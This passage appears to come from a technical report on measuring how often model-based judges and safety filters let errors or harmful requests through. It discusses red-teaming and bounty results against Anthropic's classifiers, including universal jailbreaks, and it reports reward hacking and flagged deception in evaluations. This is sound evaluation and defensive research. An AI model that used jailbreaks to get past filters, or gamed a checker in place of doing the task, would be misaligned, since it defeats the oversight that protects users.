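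Iyengar also examined the verdicts of eight real judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call with a vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the false accept rate from 50.7% to 53.4% and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. Voting reduces the residual error only if the false accept rate grows by a smaller factor than the acceptance rate for correct answers, and on MATH-500 it grew by a larger one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptances of wrong answers by a quarter and raised those of correct ones by 7%, so voting reduced the residual error.

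*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for voting. A fixed number of checkers, all copies of one model, vote on each output, and if too few approve, the generator tries again. Watts and Sokol prove that the residual error falls exponentially as the cost of running the scheme rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe.

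The scheme was tested with six checkers and a threshold of four approvals. Failures fell from 62% to 15.6% in a mathematics task where a user insisted on a wrong answer, and from 22% to 3.2% in a task where a chatbot had to protect a password. The more cautious estimate predicted 17.2% and 4.2%, which was reasonably accurate at this scale. Extrapolating from that estimate gives one failure in a trillion at 109 and 160 times the cost of an unchecked answer, respectively.

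That extrapolation depends entirely on the condition about the most-approved output. Suppose 99.9% of outputs are correct and each checker approves them 90% of the time, while the other 0.1% are wrong and each checker approves them 95% of the time. If 100 checkers must all approve, 18% of accepted outputs are wrong. With 200 checkers, 98% are. Adding checkers favours the outputs that each checker is most likely to approve, which in this example are the wrong ones.

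A sample of 100 outputs would miss this wrong answer 90% of the time, so samples of the size Watts and Sokol used cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a trillion. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when there are so many possible responses. Their measured failure rates are still useful evidence for those two tasks. More generally, developers can treat a panel of judges as a single checker and measure its combined verdict on labelled outputs. The resulting bound does not require the judges to be independent.

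### Errors in the labels

All these measurements depend on reference labels for which outputs are wrong, and those labels often contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for HumanEval's reference solutions and about 20% for PRM800K, a large set of labels for steps in mathematical reasoning. In another case, researchers built a set of supposedly wrong answers from a model's mistakes, and 16.4% turned out to be correct.

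Label errors can bias a measured rate in either direction. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accepted outputs is wrong, and a reviewer catches every wrong output but also marks 1% of correct outputs as wrong. The reviewer will report about 11 errors per 1,000, and a larger sample will make that estimate more precise without removing the bias. To measure a residual error of 0.1%, the reviewer must wrongly flag far fewer than 1 in 1,000 correct outputs.

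Errors that reviewers miss make the system look safer than it is. If reviewers find no errors in 3,000 accepted outputs, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%. If they catch only half of all errors, the limit should be 0.2%. This correction requires an estimate of the fraction of errors they miss, for example from outputs with planted errors or from a second, more careful review.

The estimate also assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch the errors that pass the checker as the ones used to test them. This is least plausible when the labels come from another language model, because language models often accept the same wrong answers. If the labelling model misses every error that the checker misses, the measured residual error will be zero however large the sample. To get an estimate that does not depend on the labelling model, people can label a random part of the sample without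 seeing either model's verdict.

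## Measuring how much a safety filter lets through

Labelling is hardest for safety filters because harmful items are rare and the ones a filter misses look like ordinary traffic. Developers can measure refusals on real traffic fairly easily, since the filter logs what it blocks and users complain when it blocks something harmless. To find the harmful items it missed, someone has to search the traffic it allowed.

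The escape rate is the share of harmful items that pass the filter, and it depends heavily on whether an item is a message, a conversation, a user or an attack attempt. Suppose 100 attackers each send 20 harmful requests, and the filter misses each request independently with probability 5%. The escape rate is 5% of requests, but about 64 of the 100 attackers get at least one request through. If a single answer can do serious harm, the share of attackers who succeed matters more. If an attacker needs all 20 answers, independent misses would almost never be enough, but a method that defeats the filter every time would be. Developers therefore search for universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most or all questions in a field.

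The escape rate b is the share of harmful conversations that pass the filter, so its denominator excludes harmless ones. If 0.02% of all conversations are harmful and pass the filter, that figure is pb in the notation of the first section, where p is the share of all conversations that are harmful. The escape rate is then 20% if p is 0.1%, and 2% if p is 1%.

### Test items with known labels

The easiest method is to run the filter on items known to be harmful and count how many pass. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, which a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's output.

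Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which announced the method, reports a test of a version aimed at chemical weapons. The researchers combined attack techniques into prompts on ten forbidden questions and kept only the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training. They held out 5,681 prompts whose techniques did not appear in the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of these prompts on its own and to 4.4% with the classifiers.

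The 4.4% success rate depends on both the model and the filter. The filter's own escape rate should count only attempts that the model would have answered without it. That rate is 4.4/86, or 5.1%, if every attempt that succeeded with the classifiers would also have succeeded without them. The two figures can differ much more on other data. In a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier prototype, the classifiers cut the success rate from about 14% to 0.5%. The 0.5% is about a ninth of 4.4%, mainly because most of those prompts failed even without a filter. Dividing 0.5 by 14 gives an escape rate of about 3.6%.

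If the 5,681 attempts were independent, sampling error would give the 4.4% rate a range of about 3.9% to 4.9%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the attempts share ten questions and a limited set of techniques, and a language model judged the answers. The researchers also set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts in their jailbreak data as possible, within limits on false refusals. If those data included the held-out attempts, 4.4% is slightly too low.

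Testers can also plant harmful items in live traffic, which checks the whole system and not just the classifier. During human testing of the prototype, Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error was sending users a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged it. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those items as caught.

Known harmful items measure the escape rate only for harmful traffic that resembles them. Real attackers adapt to the filter, as generators do in training, so a fixed test set tends to become easier for the filter to catch than current attacks.

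### Auditing the traffic that passed

A random audit uses real traffic, so it avoids the question of whether the test data resembles that traffic. People label a random sample of the items that passed the filter, and the share of harmful items in the sample is an estimate of the share among all passed items. Auditors usually divide the passed items into strata by filter score and sample each stratum separately, because most harmful items probably have fairly high scores.

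In the following example, one million items passed in a month, 50,000 of them with scores just below the blocking threshold.

| | Near the threshold | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Items that passed | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Items labelled | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful items found | 10 | 0 |
| Estimated escapes | 250 | 0 |
| 95% upper limit on escapes | about 420 | about 1,425 |

The estimate is 250 escapes. But by the rule of three, finding no harmful items in a sample of 2,000 from the lower stratum is compatible with a rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,425 of its 950,000 items. Suppose the filter also blocked 4,000 harmful items that month, a count that requires reviewing blocked items. The escape rate is then 250/4,250, or about 6%, if the lower stratum contains no harmful items, and 1,675/5,675, or about 30%, if it contains 1,425. Allowing for sampling error in both strata, with joint confidence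 of 95%, raises the upper limit to about 36%.

Equal samples are a poor design here because nearly all the uncertainty is in the large stratum. If auditors had labelled 20,000 low-scoring items and still found nothing harmful, the number of harmful items in that stratum would be at most about 142, and the escape rate would be at most about 9%, treating the estimate of 250 as exact. Even a simple random sample of 4,000 items would have given a better upper limit. Such a sample would contain one harmful item on average, and finding one gives the same estimate of 250 with an upper limit of about 1,190, or an escape rate of 23%. But the estimate would be much less stable, because the sample could easily have contained no harmful items, or three.

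Labelling mistakes also matter more in the large, lower-scoring stratum, where each item labelled harmful adds 475 to the estimate, compared with 25 near the threshold. A single false alarm there would raise the estimate from 250 to 725, so a second reviewer should check every item labelled harmful in that stratum.

The proportions in this example are close to those of a real filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor system, in which a low-compute first stage screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. In a December 2025 trial on production traffic, about 5.5% of it went to the second stage, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. Per million queries, that is roughly 500 refusals, 54,500 queries that passed the second stage, and 945,000 that only the first stage examined.

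An audit of this system would need far more labels because the system blocks so little. Even if all 500 refusals were correct, finding no harmful queries in a sample of 2,000 from the largest group could not rule out about 1,400 escapes, an escape rate of 74%. To show that this group contains no more than 25 escapes, which would make the escape rate about 5%, people would have to label about 113,000 of its queries and find none harmful.

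A language model could label that many items, but its false alarms would outnumber the harmful items it correctly flagged, and correcting for its errors becomes very imprecise when harmful items are so rare. It is safer to use the model only to sort the passed items into better strata, and to have people label a random sample from each. A poor model then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

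### Two detectors on the same traffic

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking the fish in one catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two detectors in place of two catches, as long as both examine the same traffic and people confirm what the detectors flag.

Suppose detector A finds 80 harmful items, detector B finds 60, and 48 items are on both lists. B found 48 of A's 80 items, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all harmful items, its 60 finds imply a total of 100. In general,

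estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The two detectors found 92 different items between them, so an estimated 8 escaped both. If A is the filter in use, its estimated escape rate is 20%.

The calculation assumes that the harmful items detector A misses are no harder for detector B to find than the ones A catches. Suppose the traffic also contained 50 harmful items in a style that neither detector can recognise. The counts would still be 80, 60 and 48, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150 and A's escape rate would be 47%. The usual formula for sampling error gives a range of about 92 to 108, which excludes the true total, and running the detectors on more traffic would narrow that range without correcting the estimate.

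The estimate can also be too high. This happens when A specialises in one kind of harm and B in another, so few items appear on both lists. For filters trained on similar data, shared blind spots are the more likely problem, as they were for the panels of judges described earlier.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence about which detectors make a good pair. They compared two external classifiers, which are separate language models, with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. On attempts by human attackers, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger external classifier's scores than the two external classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe and an external classifier would therefore probably give a better estimate than two external classifiers. But the lower correlation doesn't make their scores independent, and the correlations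 may differ for harmful items in real traffic.

A random sample labeled by people is the only second detector guaranteed to be independent of the first. With that choice, capture-recapture becomes the audit described above and needs as many labels. With two automatic detectors, the estimate is probably a lower bound on the number of harmful items.

### Red teaming and bounties

In red teaming, people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and bounty programmes pay them for what they find. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack their prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would obtain answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, for an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model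 without safeguards would give, though nine contained answers to more than six at that level.

The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. An escape rate therefore means little without a refusal rate for the same version. The later version refused far less often and did well on the synthetic attempts, but it did not face these 4,720 hours of attacks.

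In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded by the classifiers. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

This result proves that an escape was possible, but one in 300,000 is not the escape rate. Most of the chats were failed attempts or steps towards a working method. The person who found the method could then reuse it, with an escape rate close to 100% on the eight questions. How often harmful requests succeed in real use depends on how many attackers find such a method, how widely they share it and how soon the developer notices.

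Two conditions of the exercise made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Anthropic points out that participants had an automatic grader that told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would not have, and that the company left the filter unchanged all week. But bounty hunters may lack the skill or motivation of the most dangerous attackers. When Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version of their system, no participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got the model to answer every question in similar detail to an unguarded one. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

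Hours of effort are often a better unit than attempts because they measure how much work an attacker must do, though they are still rough. For the older type of system that Cunningham and colleagues retested, people reported spending an average of 27 hours to find each of the four methods that got every question answered. The only such method found against the next design took 100 hours, but one discovery is weak evidence of how long another would take.

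### Estimating very rare failures

When failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, researchers can make them more common in a controlled way, count them and calculate the original rate from that count. The methods below do this for a model's answers to chosen prompts, and researchers have mostly tried them on models without a filter. To apply them to a filter, a tester would count an answer as a failure if a judge finds it harmful and the filter passes it. Dividing the rate of such failures by the rate of harmful answers gives the escape rate for those prompts.

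Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They change a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one once in 10, with every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as before. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model then contains about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of one in 10,000. If the 500 answers were sampled from the original model instead, there would be no harmful answer among them 95% of the time.

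On 313 harmful requests, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per request, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Results also depend on the number of tries. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely word. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

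The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the worst rephrasing raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.0002 to 0.45. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how often users will get harmful answers. The estimation method also requires access to the model's weights, and it counts an answer as harmful if a trained judge gives it a score of at least 0.75.

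**Amplify, locate, estimate.** Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, one before and one after training that made a failure rarer. Their method has three steps:

1. Amplify. Take the change that training made to the probability of each next token, reverse it and go further in the same direction until the failure is common.
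2. Locate. Scan different strengths of amplification, without labelling anything, to find a range where the logarithm of the failure rate seems to change in a straight line.
3. Estimate. Label about 1,000 outputs at one strength in that range. The failures give both the rate there and, through their token probabilities, the slope of the line. Extend the line back to the original models.

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a strength 5.5 units away from the trained model. If the slope were 1.5 per unit, the trained model's failure rate would be 12.1% × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.6 would give about 2 in 100,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate substantially at that distance.

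Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000. One of the others was 12% of the direct count, and another was too high by a factor of five. Reichherzer and colleagues also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. It worked well when the amplified model made the same kinds of mistake as the original, but when the mistakes differed, one estimate was too low by a factor of 77. An auditor cannot tell which case applies without doing the direct count that the method is meant to replace.

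All these tests used short pieces of code from one model, Qwen3-8B, and identified failures with fixed rules or executable tests. For harmful text, a trained judge would usually have to identify failures, and its errors would add to those of the extrapolation.

Subset simulation, a method from structural engineering, estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, a probability of one in 100,000 is the product of five probabilities of one in ten. The method keeps the tenth of the samples that come closest to failure, generates more samples like those, and repeats. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes some ten million samples with direct sampling, compared with about 100,000 with subset simulation.

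*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to language models. It measures closeness to failure using the internal representations of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. It then estimates how likely a violation is in each turn of conversation if a given share of users are attackers. For shares of at least one in 1,000, the best version of the method differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the comparison cannot confirm an accuracy of 2.6%.

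The cascade estimates how often a conversation falls in a region close to known failures, which is not quite the same as how often it is a violation. Wang and colleagues correct for the difference with

violation rate = rate of falling in the region × precision / recall

Precision is the share of conversations in the region that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that fall in the region. If 0.2% of conversations fall in the region, precision is 60% and recall is 80%, then the violation rate is 0.2% × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15%. Both precision and recall are estimated from data that a judge has labelled. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on how many violations the region misses, so building the calibration data involves the original problem of finding unflagged harmful items.

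Another limitation for safety is that the proved guarantee bounds only how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability. A user of the filter needs to know how far the estimate could fall below it.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound, for each prompt, on how many answers a model produces before an unsafe one appears. If each answer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, there is a 10% chance that an unsafe one appears within about 105,000 answers. Most prompts produce no unsafe answer within any realistic number of answers, so the paper uses methods from survival analysis, which was designed for incomplete data, such as medical trials that end while some patients are still alive.

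A target of 90% means that at least 90% of new prompts should last as long as their bounds. Successive answers may depend on each other, but the prompts must be independent draws from one population. The proof subtracts an allowance from the target, which depends on the size of the calibration set and can be large. With 1,000 calibration prompts and 90% confidence in the calibration, the allowance is at least 12.7 percentage points, so the guaranteed share is at most 77.3%. "Unsafe" again means whatever the automatic auditor labels unsafe, and the guarantee does not cover the auditor's mistakes.

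All these estimates inherit their judge's mistakes, as BEAVER's bounds inherit those of its oracle, and more efficient sampling does not reduce them.

### What developers and platforms publish

The table collects the main published figures for Anthropic's two generations of classifiers.

| Measurement | Result | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, synthetic attacks | 4.4% succeeded | Attempts that work on a model without safety training |
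| First generation, added refusals | 0.38 percentage points | 5,000 sampled conversations |
| First generation, public demonstration | 1 universal jailbreak | 339 people, over 300,000 chats |
| Second generation, red teaming | 1 high-risk vulnerability | About 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours |
| Second generation, refusals | 0.05% | Queries in a month of production traffic |

The two rows about real traffic cover only refusals, and the three about harmful requests are based on artificial requests. No row gives the share of harmful requests in real traffic that a filter let through.

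Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They therefore count attack methods rather than harmful answers, and they exclude a method that gets only four answers. Their new system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts, the lowest rate of the four systems they compared. The older type of system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per 1,000. The difference is encouraging but not conclusive. If attempts were independent and the two systems equally vulnerable, the new one would have at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time.

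The new system's 0.05% refusal rate in the paper counts all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful, although Anthropic's summary describes it as the rate on harmless queries. In the paper's own comparison, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of production queries with the older type of system. The summary reports an 87% drop because it compares 0.05% with the earlier figure of 0.38% for the original system. Two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

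Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, also describe safety in terms of the model's answers. The summary in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to harmful requests and performance comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol's to difficult requests from production and red teaming. *Path to Astra* lists the layers of OpenAI's protection against misuse for hacking: the model's refusals, classifiers and later detection. Comparing answers can show whether a new model is better than the last one, but calculating an escape rate for the classifiers would also require knowing how many harmful items reached them and how many of those passed.

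When a card does report a very low rate, readers need the sample size to interpret it. Reichherzer and colleagues quote several examples from evaluations of model behaviour. One study found no deliberate misgrading in 2,800 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.11%. OpenAI's o1 card reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to about 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive, though the rate of flags may differ from the rate of actual deception. The GPT-6 Astra card gives one rate as 0.0%, and rounding alone would allow anything below 0.05%.

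Some social media platforms have gone further in one respect by publishing estimates from random samples of what users saw. YouTube reported that 0.16% to 0.18% of views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules. Facebook estimated that 0.10% to 0.11% of content views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech. These are residual error rates, weighted by views. They are not escape rates, because a video that YouTube removes before anyone watches it has no views to count.

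Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found about 95% before any user complained. This figure covers only hate speech that someone found, so it does not imply an escape rate of 5%. A platform that overlooked half of all hate speech could report the same 95%.

AI developers could publish similar sampled figures, such as the number of harmful conversations per million that passed the filter, with a confidence limit and the number of conversations people labelled. If they also published a count of the harmful conversations the filter blocked, readers could calculate an escape rate for real traffic.

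## What goes wrong when a model-based check is treated as exact

Developers who treat a model-based check as exact rarely audit what it accepts, so they have no measured error rate that would show an increase. Treating the check as exact also makes it seem safe to retry without limit, train against its verdicts or change the generator, all of which can let more errors through.

### The cost of each mistake

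Suppose a generator produces a million outputs, 5% of them wrong, and a judge accepts 2% of the 50,000 wrong ones. If the developer treats the judge as exact, 1,000 wrong outputs go into use and nobody looks for them. If the generator's error rate doubles, 2,000 wrong outputs go into use, and the developer gets no warning.

The opposite mistake is to treat an exact check as probabilistic, which leads the developer to pay people to search for errors that don't exist. If they label about 3,000 accepted outputs and find no errors, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the residual error rate is at most 0.1%. This claim is true but weaker than it could be. At two minutes per output, the labelling takes 100 hours, however many outputs the system produces. Correcting the judge's 1,000 errors would take longer than that if each took more than six minutes, as a wrong payment or a wrong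 dose easily could.

The same audit would probably reveal that the judge was misfiled as exact. If the judge rejects no correct outputs, about 0.105% of what it accepts is wrong, so a sample of 3,000 contains at least one error 96% of the time, and one error is enough to show that the check isn't exact. The other errors remain, but the developer now knows about them and can add a second check or a stricter threshold. The audit might not catch a better judge, since with a residual error of 0.01% the sample would contain no errors 74% of the time.

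A developer who treats an exact check as probabilistic, for example by thinking of a proof kernel as "at least 99.9% reliable", may replace it with a cheaper judge that has the same measured reliability and lose the kernel's protection against a generator that searches for errors.

### Repeatable verdicts

A judge model run at temperature zero can make systematic errors even though it looks like a fixed rule. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) lists such a judge among its verifiers, alongside exact string matching and code tests, and calls its output "(almost) deterministic". To check for systematic errors, the researchers had two judges from other model families regrade some of the answers.

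Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove such errors. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares automated grades for university-level proofs with those of human experts. It ran every judge at temperature zero, and the most lenient judges still inflated the grades. The setting doesn't even ensure repeatability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts on repeated questions still flipped at a rate of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because of rounding and batching on the provider's servers.

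*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used a model to judge each of 774 agent runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the judge's own majority 97.7% of the time. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) had people check 177 verifier decisions, and they found 97.7% of them correct. Only the second figure is evidence of correctness, because the first measures how consistent the judge is with itself. The second corresponds to four mistakes, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 5% on the error rate.

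None of these papers claims that a judge is sound because its verdicts are repeatable, though that claim is easier to find for test suites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls compilers, test suites and linters (programs that flag suspicious code) the "gold standard" because a model cannot persuade them to pass its output. That is true, but a wrong program can still pass a weak test suite.

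### Chains named after their exact part

The full title of *VeriTrans* (2026) describes a "deterministic neuro-symbolic pipeline". A language model at temperature zero translates requirements into logic, then translates the logic back to test the translation. Ordinary software then converts the formula for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether all the conditions in a formula can hold together. AWS describes its Automated Reasoning checks as "mathematically proving" that an answer contradicts the rules. In both systems, the solver is exact but the translation is not. Both sources state that language models do the translating, so a careful reader can see that the check as a whole is not exact.

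Even careful readers mistake model-based checks for exact ones. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) classified 17 papers on verification by where each verdict gets its authority, and first placed one fact-checking system among those that rely on fixed rules or known answers. On rereading, Yin found that a GPT-4-based judge delivered the system's verdicts, and that the trusted human labels were part of the benchmark used to test the system. Yin had assessed 11 of the 17 papers only from their abstracts, as many buyers and reviewers would.

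Yin separately grades two parts of a system in which Lean checks proofs of statements that a language model wrote. Lean's kernel gets the second highest of six grades, and the statements get the lowest. Grading each step separately prevents readers from assuming that the whole chain is as reliable as the kernel.

A check can also depend on a model used before any output arrives. In the counterexample study, a language model wrote a small checking program for each theorem, and ordinary code then produced the verdicts. In the paper's words, this "shifts, rather than removes" the dependence on a model. It is still an improvement, because people can inspect a fixed program once, whereas a model judge may make a new mistake on every call. But a faulty program, like a weak test suite, repeats its mistake every time.

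### Rules that pass hard cases to a model

*SearchArt* (2026) trains a search agent with a reward it calls "rule-first, judge-fallback". Fixed rules accept an answer that clearly matches the reference. If the rules are inconclusive, for example because the answer is a paraphrase, a language model grades it.

When rules run first and a model judges only the answers they don't accept, the model may still decide almost every case that could become a false accept. Suppose a system checks 10,000 answers, 2,000 of them wrong. The rules accept 7,000 of the 8,000 correct answers and no wrong ones. The judge receives the other 3,000, including all 2,000 wrong answers. If it is right on 95% of both correct and wrong answers, it accepts 100 wrong ones. The combined check is right on 98.5% of answers, but its false accept rate is 5%, the same as the judge's. Adding rules that recognise more correct answers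 would raise the 98.5% but would not prevent any false accepts.

Developers don't always measure how often a model-based check accepts wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which consults a small model only when a rule rejects an answer. Its developers reported that training with it gave a gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points, but they didn't report how often the small model accepts wrong answers. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) handles a similar design better by measuring agreement between judges only on the items that reach them, since including items that rules had already settled would inflate the result.

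### Narrow properties and the word "verifiable"

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim an author makes, the artefact a tool runs and the verdict the tool returns. The verdict can be reliable for the artefact even when the artefact doesn't match the claim. For example, substituting x = 3 into x² = 9 proves that 3 is a solution. It doesn't prove that the equation has been fully solved, because x = −3 is also a solution and substituting 3 doesn't reveal it.

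*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) takes a similar step with programs, arguing that a candidate program is "conclusively accepted" if it returns the required output when run. This holds for the mathematical function that the tests define, which is the paper's subject, but users usually want a program that also works on other inputs. Training can widen the gap between passing the tests and doing what users want. Gupta and Joshi cite a logic benchmark whose checker tests only whether the model labels the examples correctly, although the task is to find the rule behind them. One trained model listed the labels instead of finding a rule on up to 74% of hard tasks.

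The phrase "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" encourages the same confusion. "Verifiable" only means that a program can compute the reward, and the scripts that grade agents' tool use had exploit rates of up to 22.3% across 13 leading models. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper on the PRIME training method describes exact answer matching as unhackable, and a review by Srivastava and Aggarwal presents verifiable rewards as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

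The term has also spread to medicine and science, where a model often grades answers against a list of criteria. In one medical experiment with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that did not deserve credit rose from 39% to 65% during training.

### How errors combine in a chain

If a chain accepts only correct outputs when every step works, it can accept a wrong output only when at least one step fails on it. The share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted is therefore at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. This holds even if the failures are not independent, because when two steps fail on the same output, the sum counts it twice and can only be too high.

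Suppose a program misreads 0.5% of documents, a model mistranslates 2% of them into logic, a solver makes no mistakes, and another model misstates 1% of the results. At most 3.5% of all outputs are both wrong and accepted. If the chain accepts only half of its outputs, up to 7% of the accepted ones may be wrong.

If nobody has measured the translation's failure rate, it could be anything up to 100%, and so could the total. The solver contributes zero to the sum, but this does not limit the other terms.

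*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that a loop is only as trustworthy as its least reliable verification step. This rule is useful for deciding what to repair, but it is too optimistic as an error bound. If 20 steps in a chain each fail 1% of the time, the rule gives an error rate of 1%, but the chain's error rate is about 18% if the failures are independent and could reach 20% if they are not.

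If an output has to pass several checks of the same property, a wrong output gets through only if every check misses it. The combined false accept rate is therefore at most that of the check with the lowest rate. Two judges with false accept rates of 2% and 5% together accept at most 2% of wrong outputs, and the combined rate is 0.1% only if their misses are independent. Adding a judge whose rate hasn't been measured doesn't change this bound.

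A later exact check reduces the error only for the property it tests. For example, a model might copy invoices into a database, and a program might then check that each invoice's items add up to its total. The program catches a misread price, but not a misread customer name or two price errors that cancel. If the model makes 1,000 mistakes and 700 of them make the items and total disagree, the check misses the other 300, so the error bound must still cover them.

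The sum is zero only if every step is exact. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a chain of exact steps for an agent's actions. For each action, Lean's kernel checks a proof that if a stated condition holds beforehand, another holds afterwards. The proofs cover the whole sequence if each result supplies the condition for the next action and the conditions describe the real system correctly.

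### Three objections

A very accurate judge of the right property may be better than an exact check of a different one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 wrong outputs have errors that an exact check doesn't test for. The check accepts all 300, while a judge with a 2% false accept rate accepts 20 of the 1,000.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives some evidence that judges can have this advantage. On 168 answers that are hard to match, a rule-based matcher agreed with the correct labels only 5.95% of the time. The researchers chose cases where the matcher and a judge based on OpenAI's o3 disagreed, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary answers, but it suggests that the judge was usually right in these disagreements. In training, a strong model-based verifier also mattered most when answers were hard to check.

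This is a good reason to choose the judge, but it doesn't make the judge exact. The 2% and the 300 both come from measurement, and a developer needs them to know which check is better. The exact check covers only part of the property the user wants, so its errors need measuring too. Using both checks is often best.

A strict rule also gives developers an incentive to write narrow specifications, because an exact check of a trivial property needs no audit. *QEDBENCH* uses expert graders rather than formal proofs in Lean, partly because a model might prove a weaker statement than the intended one and partly because the benchmark would then have tested skill in Lean. Developers under commercial pressure may choose differently. Requiring an error figure for every property a developer advertises would remedy this, because a narrow exact check would then reduce labelling only if the developer advertised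 nothing broader.

Every exact check carries some doubt, as the kernel bugs of 2026 showed. Calling all checks probabilistic would still make it harder to see which work is missing, because assessing a judge requires labelled outputs, while assessing a kernel requires the other kinds of evidence described earlier.

### Safety standards and safety cases

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software. The current edition of its software requirements is IEC (2010), and IEC registered the final text of a third edition for formal approval in June 2026.

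IEC's supplement *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2024) comes closest to distinguishing exact checks from probabilistic ones. It covers mathematical and logical techniques for "establishing exact properties of software" built from a formal safety specification. IEC says these techniques increase confidence that the software meets its requirements, but does not claim that they reduce the failure rate to zero. This is a sensible way to treat a proof, because the specification or the tools could still be wrong.

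The draft third edition sorts AI technology into classes. In a draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, the standard applies directly to class I, but to class II only together with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. BSI's draft of the software part also sets requirements for support tools, including testing tools. The AI classes describe the technology in a component and don't settle how to classify a chain in which a language model passes its output to an exact solver, so an assessor still has to examine each step.

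For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires risk management measures that leave a residual risk the provider can judge acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Residual risk is broader than residual error because it includes how serious the harm would be, and the article sets no numerical limit on it. A provider who wrongly classes a model judge as exact would assume the judge misses no errors when deciding whether the residual risk is acceptable.

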